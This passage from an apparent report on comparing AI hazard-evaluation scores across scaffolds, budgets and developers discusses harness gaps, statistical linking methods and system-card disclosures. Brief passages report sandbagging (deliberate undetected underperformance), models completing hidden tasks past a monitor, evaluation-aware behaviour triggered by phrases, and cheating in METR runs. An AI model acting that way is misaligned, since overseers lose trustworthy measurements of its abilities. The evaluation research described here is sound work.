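| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 81 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 62 | 50 | 23 |

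The best scores were 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter. The gap between the harnesses was 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, so no single correction for the harness would work, even for this one model. The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every setting, so a larger budget doesn't explain the gap. On the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens.

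OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) comes closest to testing a second model both ways. OpenAI ran an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark's public games. It scored 13.3 percent in the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. With retained reasoning and summaries, it scored 38.3 percent and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

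GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra at the same maximum effort. If we treat the scores as success rates, which is only approximately right, the gains are 1.4 and 3.7 logits. This suggests that the size of the gain depends on the model. But OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with its own version of the harness, while ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on a semi-private set. Both models also come from OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't show how much a Claude or Gemini model gains from its own provider's context management.

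ARC Prize has said it will report both harnesses from now on, but its *Results*, a table of headline scores, gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. The 99.95 percent for GPT-6 corresponds to the Provider Adapter, and the 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 corresponds to the Standard harness. The table also lists 97.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.1 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Without a labelled score from each harness, readers can't tell from these figures how much either model gained.

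Such a table can lead readers to compare scores from different harnesses, as journalists have already done. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. When both models use the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7 and 7.8 percent, so GPT-6 Astra still leads, but by 55 points instead of 92.

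Using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the same conditions can handicap one model more than another. ARC Prize told The Decoder that it avoids provider-specific settings so that models are compared on equal terms. OpenAI replies, in effect, that it trains its models to keep their reasoning, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions that few customers encounter. A regulator can use the Standard harness to see how models compare under that harness, but the Provider Adapter is a better guide to what someone using OpenAI's own features could achieve.

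### Memory and processor limits

Even the computer a model works on can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same scaffold and tasks but six settings for memory and processing power, ranging from a strict cap at the benchmark's recommended resources for each task to no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than with the strictest one (p < 0.01).

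Increasing resources to about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of the computing set-up fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent, but the success rate didn't change by more than chance would explain (p = 0.40). Most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, so leaving them out would overcorrect the score. For example, if the score were 60 percent with crashes counted as failures, leaving out 5.8 percent of the runs would raise it to about 64 percent.

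Beyond that point, more resources helped the model solve tasks, since the success rate rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6. On one statistical task, some models start by installing a large set of software packages, which under strict limits uses up the memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the necessary mathematics themselves and need far less memory. A strict limit would therefore lower only the first group's scores.

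The effect went in the same direction in several of Anthropic's own models, though its size varied. Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models. On SWE-bench, a less demanding benchmark, raising memory to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. These effects are small compared with the ARC-AGI-3 gap but large enough to reverse a close ranking. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations.

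### Linking curves or scores at an agreed budget

If two developers record how many tokens their models had used at each success, an analyst can compare the models at any budget that both tests covered. If one developer stopped at 10 million tokens and the other at 50 million, the largest shared budget is 10 million. Unlike a correction for different scaffolds, this comparison needs no reference models. But it requires the same scaffold and comparable tasks, because each curve of success rate against budget applies only to the conditions under which it was measured.

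The developer with the smaller inference budget sets the shared budget, which can be too small to be useful. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising with the budget when the test stops. Estimating scores at larger budgets from runs with smaller budgets would solve this problem, but AISI lists that as an open question.

Plotting each model's score against its token budget supports stronger claims than comparing scores at a single agreed budget. If one model's curve lies above the other's by more than the margin of error from 1 million to 50 million tokens, its lead holds throughout that range. If the curves cross, the analyst can report the budget at which they do. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range.

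Whether the budget is set in tokens or in money can also change the ranking. In the invented table, B scores 60 percent and A scores 50 percent when both models have 100 million tokens. If B's tokens cost ten times as much as A's, the money that buys A 100 million tokens buys B only 10 million, and A leads by 50 percent to 40.

A developer can count tokens exactly, and the count never changes. But models divide text into tokens differently, and testers have to agree on which tokens to include. McFadyen and colleagues count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, so a scaffold that resends the whole record at every step uses up the budget faster.

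A budget set in dollars is closer to what an attacker would have to afford, but prices change. Epoch AI calculates costs from each model's standard prices and recalculates them if those prices weren't public at the time of the test. GPT-6 Astra's $247 solution would have exceeded the $300 limit if prices had been 22 percent higher.

Time limits reflect practical deadlines, but how much a model can do within them also depends on servers and hardware. Anthropic has noticed pass rates varying with the time of day, probably because the service slows down under heavy traffic, though it hasn't measured the effect. McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert one benchmark's 3.3-hour limit into about 7.3 million tokens, but a faster model would use more tokens in the same time.

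Tokens are therefore the best unit for linking tests, provided developers count input and output tokens separately. Anyone can then convert the counts into money at current prices and redo the comparison when prices fall. For a decision about risk, a regulator could choose the amount a plausible attacker might spend and look up each model's score at that budget.

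## Statistical models that separate model ability from scaffold effects

Published scores usually differ in scaffold, budget and tasks at once, and nobody is likely to rerun thousands of them under matched conditions. Some researchers instead pool the existing scores and fit a statistical model to them. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to compare AI models that may never have been run on the same test. Its equation has no term for the scaffold. A newer method has one and fits the data well, although much of that data could not have shown it to be wrong.

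### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. It resembles item response theory, except that each whole benchmark takes the place of a single question. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ[α_b(C_m − D_b)]

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. σ is the logistic function, the inverse of the logit, so it turns 0 into 50 percent and 1 into 73 percent. A model therefore scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The slope α_b determines how fast scores rise with capability and is lower for benchmarks that mix easy and hard tasks.

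To fit the equation, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, dropping any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. About 80 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. They then used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes (253 free values) that most closely reproduced the known scores.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks to a common scale. In an invented example, benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 2, and one model scores 50 percent on X and 27 percent on Y. The model's capability is the same on both, so Y must be harder by half a unit. Model A is tested only on X and scores 73 percent, which puts its capability half a unit above X's difficulty. Model B is tested only on Y and scores 50 percent, which puts its capability at Y's difficulty, the same point on the scale. A and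 B therefore have the same estimated capability, although their scores differ by 23 percentage points.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They call WinoGrande an anchor, but it only sets the zero point and the unit. The anchor in the linking sense is the set of models with scores on several benchmarks. Replacing WinoGrande with another benchmark changed the estimates little.

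On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and the ten strongest were within about 0.2 units of one another. The published index uses rescaled numbers and, according to Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks. Each benchmark also has a curve that converts an index value back into an expected score. Epoch AI's *interpreting eci* lists GPT-5 mini at medium effort with an index of 141.96. That model scored 78 percent on a mock school mathematics competition and 19 percent on FrontierMath.

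### Where scaffold effects end up

Epoch AI itself ran five of the benchmarks in the 2025 data, each with a consistent set-up. The other scores came from outside sources, which generally used different scaffolds for different models. Ho and colleagues left out the many specialised scaffolds built for SWE-bench Verified, because these systems are seldom tested on other benchmarks and would distort the estimates. They also list some models separately by reasoning setting, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking, which treats part of the inference budget as a property of the model being tested.

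When a model had several scores on one benchmark under different settings, only the highest was kept. This rule is reasonable because a score is a lower limit on what the model can do, but it favours models that more people have tested. If a model's true score is 60 percent and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the best of five independent measurements will average about 63.5 percent.

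Any remaining scaffold effect ends up in the equation's other terms or in its prediction errors. If every model on a benchmark uses the same scaffold and gains equally from it, the benchmark looks easier and comparisons between models are unaffected. If a model has an advantage on only one benchmark, the effect mostly shows up as a prediction error. The average model has about seven scores, so a half-unit advantage on one of them would raise the model's estimated capability by only about 0.07 units if all seven had equal influence.

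If one developer's models have better scaffolds on every benchmark, though, their estimated capability includes the whole advantage, and adding benchmarks doesn't reduce it. Hazard tests are likely to produce this pattern because each developer always runs its own model in its own scaffold.

Poor elicitation of the shared models also distorts the estimates for other models. In the invented example, suppose the shared model scored 27 percent on Y because it was run in a basic scaffold, but would have scored 50 percent in the scaffold B used. Y is then no harder than X, and B's capability is half a unit lower than the link implies. Every other model tested only on Y would be overestimated by the same amount, which is nearly as much as the best models improve in a year. With many shared models, these errors partly cancel unless most are in the same direction.

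The prediction errors are hard to interpret. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for programming. Epoch AI ran the SWE-bench tests with a consistent set-up, so the result there can't be due to Anthropic using a better scaffold of its own. But the common set-up might still suit Claude better than other models, and one score per model and benchmark isn't enough to tell that apart from specialisation in programming.

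### What kind of link the index provides

The index is a calibration because it puts tests of different difficulty on one scale by assuming that they measure the same ability. That assumption holds fairly well for general capability. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explains an average of 81 percent of the variation between models. But Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second dimension in essentially the same data. This dimension combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Claude models.

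*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) provides further support. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks themselves, and found that benchmarks meant to test different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked models as similarly as benchmarks meant to test the same one. If benchmarks can't distinguish between capabilities, a single scale for general capability is reasonable, but it is less useful to a regulator who wants to know specifically whether a model can break into computer systems. The 38 benchmarks included only one set of hacking challenges, Cybench.

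Using the index to predict a model's result on a test it hasn't taken is called projection. Ho and colleagues projected METR's time horizons with a regression in which the predicted horizon is exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the model's score on the index. The regression had an R² of 0.85, equivalent to a correlation of 0.92, which would meet Dorans's minimum of 0.866 for a concordance. But an error of 0.2 in C, about the spread among the ten strongest models, changes the predicted horizon by a factor of 2.1.

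Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark scores often depend heavily on the prompt, scaffold and inference budget, and that these often differ from those in real products. The index therefore rates models under the particular conditions in which they were tested. These ratings are good enough to track progress over several years, but they are weak evidence about which of two leading models is more capable.

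### Splitting a system into model and scaffold

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) add the missing scaffold term in *Agent Psychometrics*. They use the earlier logit equation without the interaction γ, so a system's ability is the sum of one number for the model and one for the scaffold. They fit the equation to results on individual tasks from four programming benchmarks. Leaderboards rarely share a complete system, but they often share a model or a scaffold, and Ge and colleagues use these overlaps to link them. They exclude systems that combine several models or don't disclose which model they use.

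Ge and colleagues tested the split mainly by hiding some of the results and predicting them. They compared their equation with a standard version that gives every combination of model and scaffold its own ability and therefore allows any interaction. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering. On SWE-bench Verified the split reached 0.939, 0.001 below the standard version, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0 the two were indistinguishable. The other two benchmarks use one scaffold for every model, so they can't test the split.

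This result is compatible with the large interactions in the crossed experiments because AUC is a coarse measure here. Most of the ordering comes from some tasks being much harder than others. When Ge and colleagues hid whole systems instead of single results, a baseline that used only each task's average success rate reached an AUC of 0.852 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.839 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The split raised these figures to 0.930 and 0.923.

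Ge and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the two numbers on SWE-bench Verified. Taking the maximum assumes that a system is as good as its better component, while taking the minimum assumes that it is only as good as its worse one. Both formulas reached 0.937, despite these opposite assumptions about what a scaffold does. A version that let each model have its own sensitivity to scaffolds reached 0.939, the same as plain addition. Because the measure barely separates such different formulas, it is unlikely to detect a moderate interaction between model and scaffold.

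#### The correlation of 0.974

Terminal-Bench 2.0 allows a more direct check because it includes results for every model in one scaffold, Terminus 2, as well as results from outside teams using their own scaffolds. Ge and colleagues first estimated the models' abilities from the Terminus 2 runs alone. They then repeated the estimate with all 112 model-scaffold combinations, which covered 38 models, using the split between model and scaffold effects to remove the scaffolds' contributions. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.974.

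Ge and colleagues caution that the split may hardly have constrained the fit, because the average model had runs in only about three scaffolds, Terminus 2 and two others. For example, if only one model has used a scaffold, and it performs one logit better there than in Terminus 2, the fit can give that scaffold a value of about 1. The equation fits equally well whether the scaffold helps every model by that amount or only this one, so the scaffold's value includes any interaction between the scaffold and the model.

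A count of the unknowns shows how much a data set can test. If all the results connect, the number of independent checks on additivity is

pairs − models − scaffolds + 1

Li and colleagues tested five models in each of four scaffolds, which provides 20 − 5 − 4 + 1 = 12 checks from only 20 pairs. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the number of checks is 75 minus the number of scaffolds. A scaffold tested with only one model adds one pair and one unknown, so it adds no checks. When Ge and colleagues combined all four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once.

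The comparison also isn't independent, since the Terminus 2 runs make up roughly a third of the combinations in the full data. Individual errors can also be large even when the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.974, the scatter around the line is about 23 percent of the standard deviation of the abilities. If that standard deviation were 2 logits, the typical error would be nearly half a logit, as large as the gap between models A and B in the earlier worked example on scaffolds.

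The estimates for scaffolds are less trustworthy than those for models. Ge and colleagues note that scaffolds observed only once, with a capable model, tend to have high estimates, which suggests that the fit attributes some of the model's ability to the scaffold. Claude Code's low estimate of −0.71 reflects real results, since Claude Opus 4.5 did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in several other scaffolds. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, the newer Claude Opus 5 got its best score on two of three benchmarks with Claude Code. Subtracting −0.71 from that model's results would raise its ability estimate, correcting for a disadvantage it may not have had.

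Ge and colleagues warn that model and scaffold effects may stop being additive as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. OpenAI already trains its models to keep their reasoning between requests, which helps only if the scaffold preserves that reasoning.

### Rankings and distances to a threshold

A regulator may want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than an older one, or whether it has passed a fixed danger threshold. A link between tests can be good enough to compare the two models but useless for checking the threshold. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1 logits, every task has a difficulty of 0, and a better scaffold adds exactly one logit for every model. The regulator treats a success rate above 60 percent as dangerous.

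| Model | Basic scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Ability −1 | 27% | 50% |
| Ability 0 | 50% | 73% |
| Ability 1 | 73% | 88% |

The models rank in the same order in both scaffolds, and the correlation between their measured abilities is exactly 1. But the second model is below the threshold in one scaffold and well above it in the other. Adding a constant to every ability measured in one scaffold doesn't change the correlation, so a correlation of 0.974 is possible even if every model's measured ability shifts by a large amount.

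Ge and colleagues' results show the same contrast. Their method ranks successes above failures almost as well as a version fitted to all the data, including the hidden results. That version reached 0.949 on SWE-bench Verified. They also used the split between model ability and scaffold effects to predict the abilities of 30 held-out systems from that benchmark. Each system combined a model and a scaffold that appeared separately elsewhere in the data. The predictions were off by 0.79 logits on average, which means predicting 69 or 31 percent instead of 50 on tasks that a system passes half the time.

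Some of the error comes from imprecise estimates of the two parts and some from interactions, but the average doesn't show how much comes from each. Ge and colleagues matched the prediction's accuracy by ignoring it and running about ten randomly chosen tasks on the new system. With about 40 tasks, starting from the prediction made little difference.

As in Li and colleagues' experiment, rankings are reliable only between models whose abilities are far apart. In Ge and colleagues' fit to all four benchmarks, the abilities of the 74 models range from −5.0 to 3.7 logits, so an error of 0.79 will seldom reverse the order of a randomly chosen pair. But the ten strongest models, which matter most for hazard decisions, span only 1.6 logits, so the same error could more easily reverse their order.

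A constant δ also cancels when a regulator compares a new model with an accepted one in the same scaffold. If the threshold is instead a score on particular tasks, the regulator needs to know both δ and the model's own γ.

### Data on safety behaviour

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply the same kind of statistical model to tests closer to a regulator's concerns. They tested 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks, which check whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. These benchmarks measure how a model behaves, not whether it could carry out an attack, so the results don't show where any model stands relative to a capability threshold.

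The equation gives each question its own slope as well as its own difficulty. All the models ran with the same settings, with no added randomness and at most 1,024 tokens per answer. Even so, one trait explained only 47 percent of the variation in the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, while three traits explained 77 percent. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Abilities on two benchmarks of harmful requests correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests. A single safety score would therefore depend on which benchmarks went into it, regardless of the scaffold.

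Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks supposed to measure the same concept often ranked the models differently. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject. If the same is true of hazard tests, two developers' tests of "cyber capability" may measure different abilities, and matching the scaffolds wouldn't be enough to calibrate the tests.

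Results for individual questions can at least expose some differences in test conditions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a statistic that compares a model's pattern of answers with the pattern expected at its estimated ability. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones gets a suspicious value even if its total score is normal. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should act with maximum caution. In some cases, this instruction applied only to one category of harm or only after a trigger phrase. The statistic caught at least 80 percent of these selective changes, at a threshold that also flagged 10 percent of ordinary models.

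When the instruction covered every question, the answers could look like those of a model with a different ability, and detecting this required an earlier estimate for the same model. Scaffolds should affect the pattern of successes in a similar way. A scaffold that helps equally with all tasks produces a pattern that looks normal, while one that helps only with long tasks may produce a pattern that would be unusual at any single ability level.

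### What the data must contain

An analyst can correct for scaffolds only if the data let them estimate the equation's terms separately. The table lists the requirements and how far Ge and colleagues' data, among the best available, meet them.

| What the data must contain | What the analyst can't do without it | In the data of Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A result for each task | Estimate each task's difficulty or notice odd patterns | Yes |
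| The scaffold, prompt and budget behind each result | Include the conditions in the equation | Scaffold only |
| Tasks common to the tests, or systems that took both | Separate task difficulty from ability | Yes, through shared models and scaffolds |
| The same models on the same tasks in both scaffolds | Estimate the average gain, δ | About three scaffolds per model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Several models in each scaffold, including some like the model in question | Separate δ from γ and judge how much γ varies | Partly; 46 of 72 scaffolds appear once |
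| Repeated runs of each combination | Separate γ from chance | On Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Tasks that the systems sometimes pass and sometimes fail | Measure a gain, since scores of 0 or 100 percent hide it | For many tasks |
| The position of the danger threshold, measured under stated conditions | Say how far a model is from danger | No |

Even after this correction, if a model has run in only one of the scaffolds, an analyst can give only a range for its likely ability, based on how much γ varied among the reference models. If the danger threshold lies within that range, the analyst can't tell the regulator whether the model has reached it, and someone has to run the model again.

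Test conditions need to be recorded even when results are labelled by developer. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that the contributor accounted for about 9 percent of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. But they caution that the contributor label also captures differences in training and documentation, so a correction based on it would also remove real differences between models. They also found that answers to some questions stayed correlated after allowing for ability. Standard statistical models assume no such correlation, so their margins of error will usually be too narrow.

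The small number of models is another limit. Human tests often have thousands of examinees, while slopes estimated from fewer than 200 models can be unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and selected the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in the first half. On one benchmark, those questions kept only 28 percent of their steepness in the second half. Adding assumptions about plausible slopes raised this to 68 percent. A scaffold term for each developer would have to be estimated from far fewer models.

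Secrecy makes shared tasks hard to obtain, so an analyst might try to predict a task's difficulty without any results on it. Ge and colleagues tested this by having language models rate each task on features such as the specialised knowledge it required. The models based their ratings on the task's description, tests, reference solution and surrounding code, so for a secret hazard test the developer would have to produce the ratings itself. Ge and colleagues fitted the relation between features and difficulty on three benchmarks and used it to predict results on a fourth. For SWE-bench Pro the AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.57 for a simple baseline and 0.91 for an equation fitted to the benchmark's actual results. For GSO, a very hard benchmark on making software faster, the figures were 0.74, 0.64 and 0.91. Ge and colleagues recommend such predictions only as a coarse first estimate, to be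 refined as real results arrive.

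## What developers' and institutes' hazard reports allow to be compared

A statistical correction requires a record of the conditions under which each score was obtained. For hazard tests, the main public record is the system card, a report that a developer publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic and OpenAI published new cards two days apart in September 2026, the *System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic's card covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with looser and tighter safeguards, respectively.

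Both companies used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the hacking benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and a test in which models predict whether altered virus shells will assemble. Their results should therefore be easier to compare than those in the regulator's example, where each developer wrote its own exercises.

### What the two companies disclose

VCT consists of laboratory scenarios, each followed by several statements. A model gets credit only if it picks out all the true statements and none of the false ones. Human virologists average 22.1 percent. ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. It uses 16 markers of progress, called capability flags, to record how far the model gets towards running its own code on the target. The table shows what each company states in its description of these tests.

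| | VCT, OpenAI | VCT, Anthropic | ExploitBench, OpenAI | ExploitBench, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 322 questions | Number not stated | 41 flaws | 41 flaws |
| Scaffold | Not stated | Not stated | Internal, not described | The benchmark's standard one |
| Tools and materials | Not stated | Not stated | Source code, patch, programs, debugging tools | Vulnerable program and patch; tools not stated |
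| Attempts | Not stated | Several; number not stated | 5 | 5 in each of two modes |
| Budget | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 300 turns |
| Safeguards | Model can refuse | Off for several tests in this group; not stated for this one | Not stated | Off |
| Tuning effort | Several methods tried; amount not stated | Not stated | Several methods tried; amount not stated | Not stated |
| Result | 55.8%, or 63.1% counting refusals as correct | 58% | 100%, pooling five attempts | 11.8 of 16 flags per attempt |

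Developers can publish details of how they run their tests. Anthropic, for example, states that a test of designing RNA sequences had a two-hour limit on tool use, a budget of one million tokens and eight attempts per model.

#### Refusals on the virology test

GPT-6 Astra refuses some virology questions. OpenAI reports a score of 55.8 percent with refusals counted as failures and 63.1 percent with refusals counted as successes, and treats the second figure as a conservative upper bound. The difference implies that the model refused about 7.3 percent of the questions. Leaving those out gives 0.558 / (1 − 0.073), or 60.2 percent. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent, so GPT-6 Astra is about 2 points behind it if refusals count as failures, 2 points ahead if they are left out, and 5 points ahead if they count as successes.

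Another biology test has 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI set the threshold at 80 percent. Whether GPT-6 Astra reached it depends on how refusals are counted. The model scored 63 percent with refusals counted as failures and 90 percent with them counted as successes.

Anthropic took several of its biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier version of the model without safeguards, which seldom refuses. But removing safeguards can change more than how often a model refuses. Anthropic suspects that some of Mythos 5.1's scientific weaknesses are worse in that version. On three new biology tests, a similar version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than the standard model on two and worse on one.

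The way a company implements a test matters too. Anthropic recently updated its version of VCT to support the reasoning settings of newer models, and has scores for two older models on both versions. Claude Opus 5 fell from 59 to 55 percent, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56 to 59. Their average hardly changed, but their order reversed. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and chance may explain them. But the gap between the two models still shifted by 7 points, so a 2-point gap between Anthropic's model and OpenAI's is far too small to rank them.

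The companies also interpret the same score differently. Anthropic calls a VCT result notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1 percent, while OpenAI's threshold is 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Both new models score well above these thresholds, but a model that scored 25 percent would pass only Anthropic's.

#### Pooled and average scores on ExploitBench

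OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if the model runs its own code in any of five attempts. Otherwise, it counts every flag the model reached at least once across those attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent under this method. Anthropic reports an average of 11.8 out of 16 flags per attempt, or 74 percent. It also charts a pooled score, but over three attempts.

Under OpenAI's rule, Mythos 5.1 would score at least 74 percent, because pooling attempts can't lower a score. It might score 100 percent, since it ran its own code in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54 percent. If every flaw had that same chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would produce at least one success on 98 percent of the flaws. If the successes were all on the same flaws, only a little over half of the flaws would get full credit. The score could be calculated from the results for each flaw and attempt, without any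 new runs.

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score can't show how far the model's ability exceeds what the test requires. OpenAI also suspects that the model's knowledge of past vulnerabilities inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

Anthropic's two modes amount to a small scaffold experiment. In the second mode, the scaffold prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, and the average number of flags rose from 11.80 to 12.61, an increase of 5 percentage points.

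#### Different tests with the same name

ExploitGym contains 869 known flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic both count a success only if an AI judge confirms that the model exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI limits tokens but not time, whereas Anthropic gives its models two or six hours. An analyst can't convert between these budgets without knowing how many tokens Anthropic's models used.

In Anthropic's runs, the model being tested is also the judge. If a new model judged more strictly than its predecessor, it would lose points for a reason unrelated to hacking, and readers couldn't tell from the scores alone.

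The virus-shell tests differ even more, though both companies developed theirs with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. OpenAI gives its model web access and 5,000 sequences with measured results, and asks it to predict the results for 1,100 more. Anthropic provides no internet access and no measured results for the sequences in question, and in the condition that counts towards its threshold, the model has to rely on reasoning alone. OpenAI's test mainly measures how well a model learns from data, while Anthropic's mainly measures its knowledge of biology. The results therefore don't show that Mythos 5.1 is better than GPT-6 Astra at either task, even though Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's threshold and GPT-6 Astra fell short of OpenAI's.

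The disclosed facts support the following links:

| Test | Strongest link between the two companies' results | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Rough comparison of the systems as tested; social moderation for the models | The same treatment of refusals, and a model tested in both set-ups |
| ExploitBench | Social moderation, with limits on the possible pooled score | Results for each attempt, and harder tasks |
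| ExploitGym | Social moderation | Token counts and a common judge |
| Virus shells | Social moderation | Several models that take both versions, which would allow projection |

### Tuning effort and lower bounds

The least documented condition in both cards is how hard each company worked to elicit its model's best performance. METR has been more explicit about its own effort. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did lighter work on the rest. METR regards the published horizons as reasonable lower bounds and says that proper elicitation can make a very large difference.

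Uneven tuning weakens comparisons within METR's own results. In a made-up example, a heavily tuned model has a horizon of four hours and a lightly tuned one has three. Both figures can be correct as lower bounds, but the second model might reach five hours if it were tuned as heavily. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2 percent with high, a difference of about 1.2 logits.

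Anthropic tried to match tuning effort when it tested whether models could complete hidden tasks without a monitor detecting them. It optimised prompts for an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, using a process equivalent to the one it had used for Mythos 5.1. The older model succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning mode off and 13.9 percent with it on. However, Mythos 5.1 also faced a stronger monitor, so the test conditions were still not equal.

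A model may also underperform deliberately, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

Lower bounds also depend on what counts as a success. METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differ only in how it scored runs in which the model cheated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, though the model, scaffold and budget were the same. By comparison, raising the token budget 20-fold multiplied AISI's horizon estimates for the strongest models by about seven. If another institute published a single figure of 50 hours for a different model, readers could not tell which model had the longer horizon without knowing how that institute scored cheating.

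Academic papers are a poor substitute for the missing information. Starace summarises an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) of 4,766 papers that evaluated language models. The median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of its evaluation. That gap is about as wide as the 95 percent interval (158 to 169) around the score of 162 that Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 on its own version of the index. The audit measures how far published claims lag behind frontier conditions in general, not how a scaffold affects any one model.

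### When outsiders test the same model

Comparing two organisations' results for the same model can show how much the tester affects the score. SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied the VCT questions, tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and got 57.8 percent after leaving out refusals. OpenAI's own result, scored the same way, is about 60.2 percent. The difference of about 2 points could easily come from chance or from the different version of the model, and it is much smaller than the 7-point difference between OpenAI's scores under its two ways of counting refusals.

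Testers agreed less closely about GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack well-defended software. OpenAI's experts asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. It ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold with web access and up to 64 helper agents. The model broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

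Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra without access to the public internet. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on one benchmark, and its successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two groups' outcomes could differ because of the targets, the helper agents, web access or the time allowed. The groups may also mean different things by "hardened", a word that OpenAI's definition of its highest cyber risk level depends on.

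Government institutes and non-profit testers also work under conditions that the developer partly controls. AISI assessed whether GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was easy to monitor, but it had limited time and couldn't complete the agentic tests. On long simulated cyber runs, OpenAI's interface left out up to 80 percent of the summaries of the model's reasoning.

METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and its reasoning, and tried it on three tasks. It judged the model likely to be more capable than the public models of the time, though still below expert level in research judgement. Because this assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, METR's agreement with the company is only weak evidence that different test conditions would lead to the same conclusion.

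### Risk levels are judgements

Both companies turn their evidence into risk levels, which determine the safeguards they apply. The levels look parallel but have different definitions:

| Hazard | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training in making or obtaining such weapons and deploying them |
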